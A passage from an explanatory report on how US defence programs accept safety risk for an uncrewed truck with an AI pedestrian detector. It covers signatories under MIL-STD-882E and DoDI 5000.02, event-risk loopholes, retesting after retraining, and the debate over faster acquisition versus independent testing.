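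The user representative speaks for the people who will operate the system and must be of equivalent rank to the official accepting the risk. The program manager must consult the representative even when deciding which lower risks to accept, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.02 Operation of the Adaptive Acquisition Framework* (2020). On a joint program, the lead service's officials accept the risks.

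Recent reforms have changed the titles of some officials who accept risk. Lopez (2026), in *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in November 2025 that portfolio acquisition executives would replace program executive officers. The Air Force switched on 4 July 2026, and *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026) treats the two titles as synonymous in the service's process guide. The Department of War's list of current instructions still shows the 2020 text of DoDI 5000.88 without amendments. Presumably, portfolio executives now accept Serious risks, and High risks still go to the acquisition executive. The department amended DoDI 5000.02 in April 2026, so a safety lead should check that text before settling the list of signatories.

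MIL-STD-882E relies on the department's old requirements process to designate the user representative for fielding. DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log* records that a new process replaced it on 15 January 2026, so the truck's program should get a new written designation.

The Army has separately given portfolio executives the authority to release equipment to soldiers, as McCallum (2026) explains in *Army Signs Streamlined MRP Aligning Authority with PAEs to Accelerate Capability Delivery*. The truck's portfolio executive could therefore approve its release but not accept a High risk. The assistant secretary who serves as the Army's acquisition executive would have to accept that risk.

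### Accepting risk for a single event

An official can also accept "event risk", the standard's term for the risk of using a specified configuration of hardware and software in one test, demonstration or deployment. For a test, the user representative comes from the command responsible for the people and equipment exposed to the risk.

Suppose the Army wants to use the truck in a two-week exercise, where it will encounter 40 people. The program can support a miss rate of 1.5 in 1,000 for real people, and the scanner fails in 1 of every 100 missed encounters. The probability of a fatal collision during the exercise is

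40 × 0.0015 × 0.01 = 0.0006

That is probability level D, a Serious risk. Over the 2,000 encounters in the truck's life, the same rates give a probability of about 0.03, which is level B, a High risk.

This makes single events a reasonable way to gain experience, but it also creates a loophole, because fifty such exercises would expose people to the same 0.03 while each acceptance would show only a Serious risk. The hazard tracking system should keep a running total, and the program should treat a series of similar events as fielding.

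### What the official receives for the truck

Suppose the program asks to field the truck after 74,000 staged encounters without a miss, mostly with dummies. The file might contain:

| Part of the file | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks | High | Code analysis of the network is incomplete, and nobody has approved a substitute |
| Estimate from trials | Below 1 in 1,000 over the truck's life: level D, Serious | Assumes that the network detects people as reliably as dummies |
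| Estimate without that assumption | Up to about 3 in 100: level B, High | Only 2,000 comparisons of people with dummies |
| Enemy interference | About 5 in 100: level B, High | Assumes five attacked encounters, with the scanner still working |
| Design limits | At most 8 meters per second, or 3.6 where someone could step out 5 meters ahead; full stop if the scanner fails; listed routes and weather only | Ordinary code enforces the speed limits and the stop |

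The official should see all of these entries. A cover page that reported only the Serious estimate would send the file to the wrong person and hide the assumption about dummies.

### Accept, restrict, test or redesign

The best reason to accept the risk as it stands is that waiting can also kill people. Suppose a crewed truck on the same routes has a 10 in 100 chance of someone aboard being killed over its service life. The uncrewed truck's two High estimates add up to about 8 in 100, so fielding it could save lives. The risk matrix doesn't include lives saved, so the program has to present this comparison separately. The program should also point out that fielding the truck would shift the risk from soldiers aboard to people on the road, who may be civilians and have no representative in the decision.

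A restriction on use takes effect immediately. If the truck is limited to a walking pace of 1.5 meters per second, the bumper becomes a useful safeguard and a remote operator has time to act. But a 40-kilometer trip would take 7.4 hours instead of 1.4, which might expose the truck and its cargo to attack for longer.

The program could instead get better evidence by repeating the 74,000 encounters, this time with volunteers behind a barrier. At one encounter a minute, the tests would take about 1,230 hours. They would remove the need for the assumption about dummies but wouldn't complete the code analysis.

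Redesign can help with both problems. Fencing most of the route and adding a second sensor would lower the estimate made without the dummy assumption to about 3 in 100,000, which is level D. Brakes that stay on until two separate systems both detect a clear path might bring the function down to SwCI 2, where incomplete tasks count as Serious risk. These changes would add cost and delay, and the truck would be less useful away from its fenced route.

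The strongest option for this truck is to restrict it to walking pace on cleared roads while the volunteer trial runs. The acquisition executive would still have to accept the High software entry. That acceptance should expire on a stated date, which the program must add because the standard doesn't require one.

### Changes that void the evidence

After fielding, a new hazard or a higher risk needs a new acceptance. The program may not know that a risk is higher until it repeats its tests, so it should define in advance what will trigger a retest.

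| Change | Evidence that may no longer apply | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | Every measured miss rate | Keep the old version in service until the new one passes |
| New camera or lens | Miss rates and recorded test images | Stage new encounters with the new camera |
| New region | Coverage of clothing, terrain, weather and the number of people encountered | Limit the truck to walking pace until local trials finish |
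| New enemy tactic | The assumed number of attacks and the scanner's failure rate | Stop or restrict the truck, then test all sensors together |

The truck's program could handle a change in these steps:

1. Record it. DoDI 5000.88 requires programs to track changes and keep an audit trail of design decisions. The safety lead should sit on the board that approves changes, and field units should report new routes and uses.
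2. Identify which entries in the acceptance file depend on whatever has changed.
3. Run the regression tests. For a retrained network, compare the old and new versions person by person, then stage new encounters that neither version has seen.
4. Recalculate the risk and send the revised file to the proper official, with the user representative's concurrence if the risk is Serious or High.
5. Install the new version on a few trucks first. Keep the last accepted version ready, so that operators can return to it if the new one performs badly.
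6. Monitor the trucks' inputs as well as their mistakes.

Returning to the old version is safe only if the safety evidence for that version still holds. If an enemy has found a pattern that defeats both versions, the program has to restrict or stop the truck instead.

Monitoring inputs can give a warning before anyone gets hurt. Suppose a tenth of the trial encounters took place at dusk. In a month with 1,000 encounters, about 100 should be at dusk, and chance would produce 130 or more in fewer than 1 month in 500. If the log contains 160, the trucks are almost certainly working in different conditions, and the overall miss rate from the trial no longer applies. This check doesn't need correct labels, but it covers only conditions that the program measures. The log may also leave out people whom both the network and the scanner missed, so units need a way to report near misses.

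### Keeping pace with software updates

Many software teams release updates every two weeks. A new trial of 74,000 encounters would take one truck about 31 working weeks, and a team on that schedule could release 15 newer versions before the trial finished.

Recordings can shorten the wait for a retrained network. If the program keeps about 30 images from each encounter, a computer that processes 100 images per second can run the network on all 74,000 recorded encounters in just over six hours. Each recording must continue to the last point at which the truck could still stop, because the new network may detect someone later than the old one did. The recordings lose value if developers keep retraining until a version passes, so every release needs some new encounters. Changing the camera would also make the recordings much less useful.

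The program can update its ordinary route display often and retrain the detector perhaps twice a year. It could also ask the acquisition executive to accept a series of versions in advance, provided the sensors and limits stay the same and each version passes listed tests. Because the standard ties event risk to a specified configuration, the program should get written agreement before relying on this arrangement.

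### The case for speed

Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll, quoted by ExecutiveGov, has called the old acquisition system "wildly risk averse" and argued that it failed to get tools to soldiers in time. Army officials expect the reforms to make acquisition up to 30 to 50 percent faster. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* attributes part of the delay to a checklist mentality and to too many technical approvers without enough expertise. The complaint about checklists has some merit, since a program can report full code coverage for an untrained network.

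The best evidence for this view is the Army's six-month trial of a shorter release process, which involved 26 programs and included a control group. Programs chose the requirements relevant to their equipment and agreed early with safety and test staff on what evidence they would need. McCallum reports faster decisions and less paperwork, and one drone program delivered more than eight months sooner. But McCallum leads the Army's work on materiel release and gives no mishap figures. Even with those figures, a six-month trial would be too short to show whether rare accidents had become more common.

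### The case for review

The same strategy gives portfolio executives direct authority over testing and engineering staff, and calls for technical experts to help reduce the testing needed for certification. It also proposes rewards for program managers who take risks that succeed. A manager could earn such a reward through luck rather than good judgment, since a truck with a 3 in 100 chance of killing someone would look like a success 97 times in 100.

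Independent testers matter more when the official responsible for delivery also supervises the program's own testers. But in May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, about half its previous staff. That office concentrates on major programs, so it might never have examined the truck anyway. Likewise, DoDI 5000.88 requires independent technical risk assessments only for major programs, though a smaller program can request an outside assessment.

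CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), a think-tank report published two months before the cuts, called for more investment in testing methods for AI. It recommended shared simulation tools, early contact between developers and testers, and contracts requiring suppliers to disclose which parts of a system use AI. It also proposed adapting test safety rules to uncrewed systems, where a failure may not endanger a crew. That change could make the truck's trials faster and better, so speed and review don't always conflict.

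Kane and Chaudhry take a similar position in their August 2026 article. They agree that many of the department's barriers to AI should have been removed long ago, but argue that it hasn't built enough capacity to evaluate what it adopts. They consider the old practice of "test now, deploy forever" obsolete for models that change constantly. They also warn that rushed evaluation can slow adoption, because operators will bypass a system if nobody has worked out how it fails.

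Both sides have a point about the truck. Removing a duplicate form does not reduce safety, but without the volunteer trial the official could not tell a Serious risk from a High one. For each proposed cut, a reviewer should ask which entry in the acceptance file would lose its evidence.

### The fiscal 2027 defense bill

Congress could change these arrangements through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version in June 2026 after debating Pentagon acquisition, among other issues (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). By 15 October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026).

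A week later, the Center for American Progress, an advocacy group, urged lawmakers in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* to include protections for safety, ethics and legal obligations in the development of military AI. *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' summary of the separate spending bill, cites the authorization bill as S. 4784. Until Congress enacts a new rule, a program that wants independent testing beyond what current policy requires has to arrange and pay for it.
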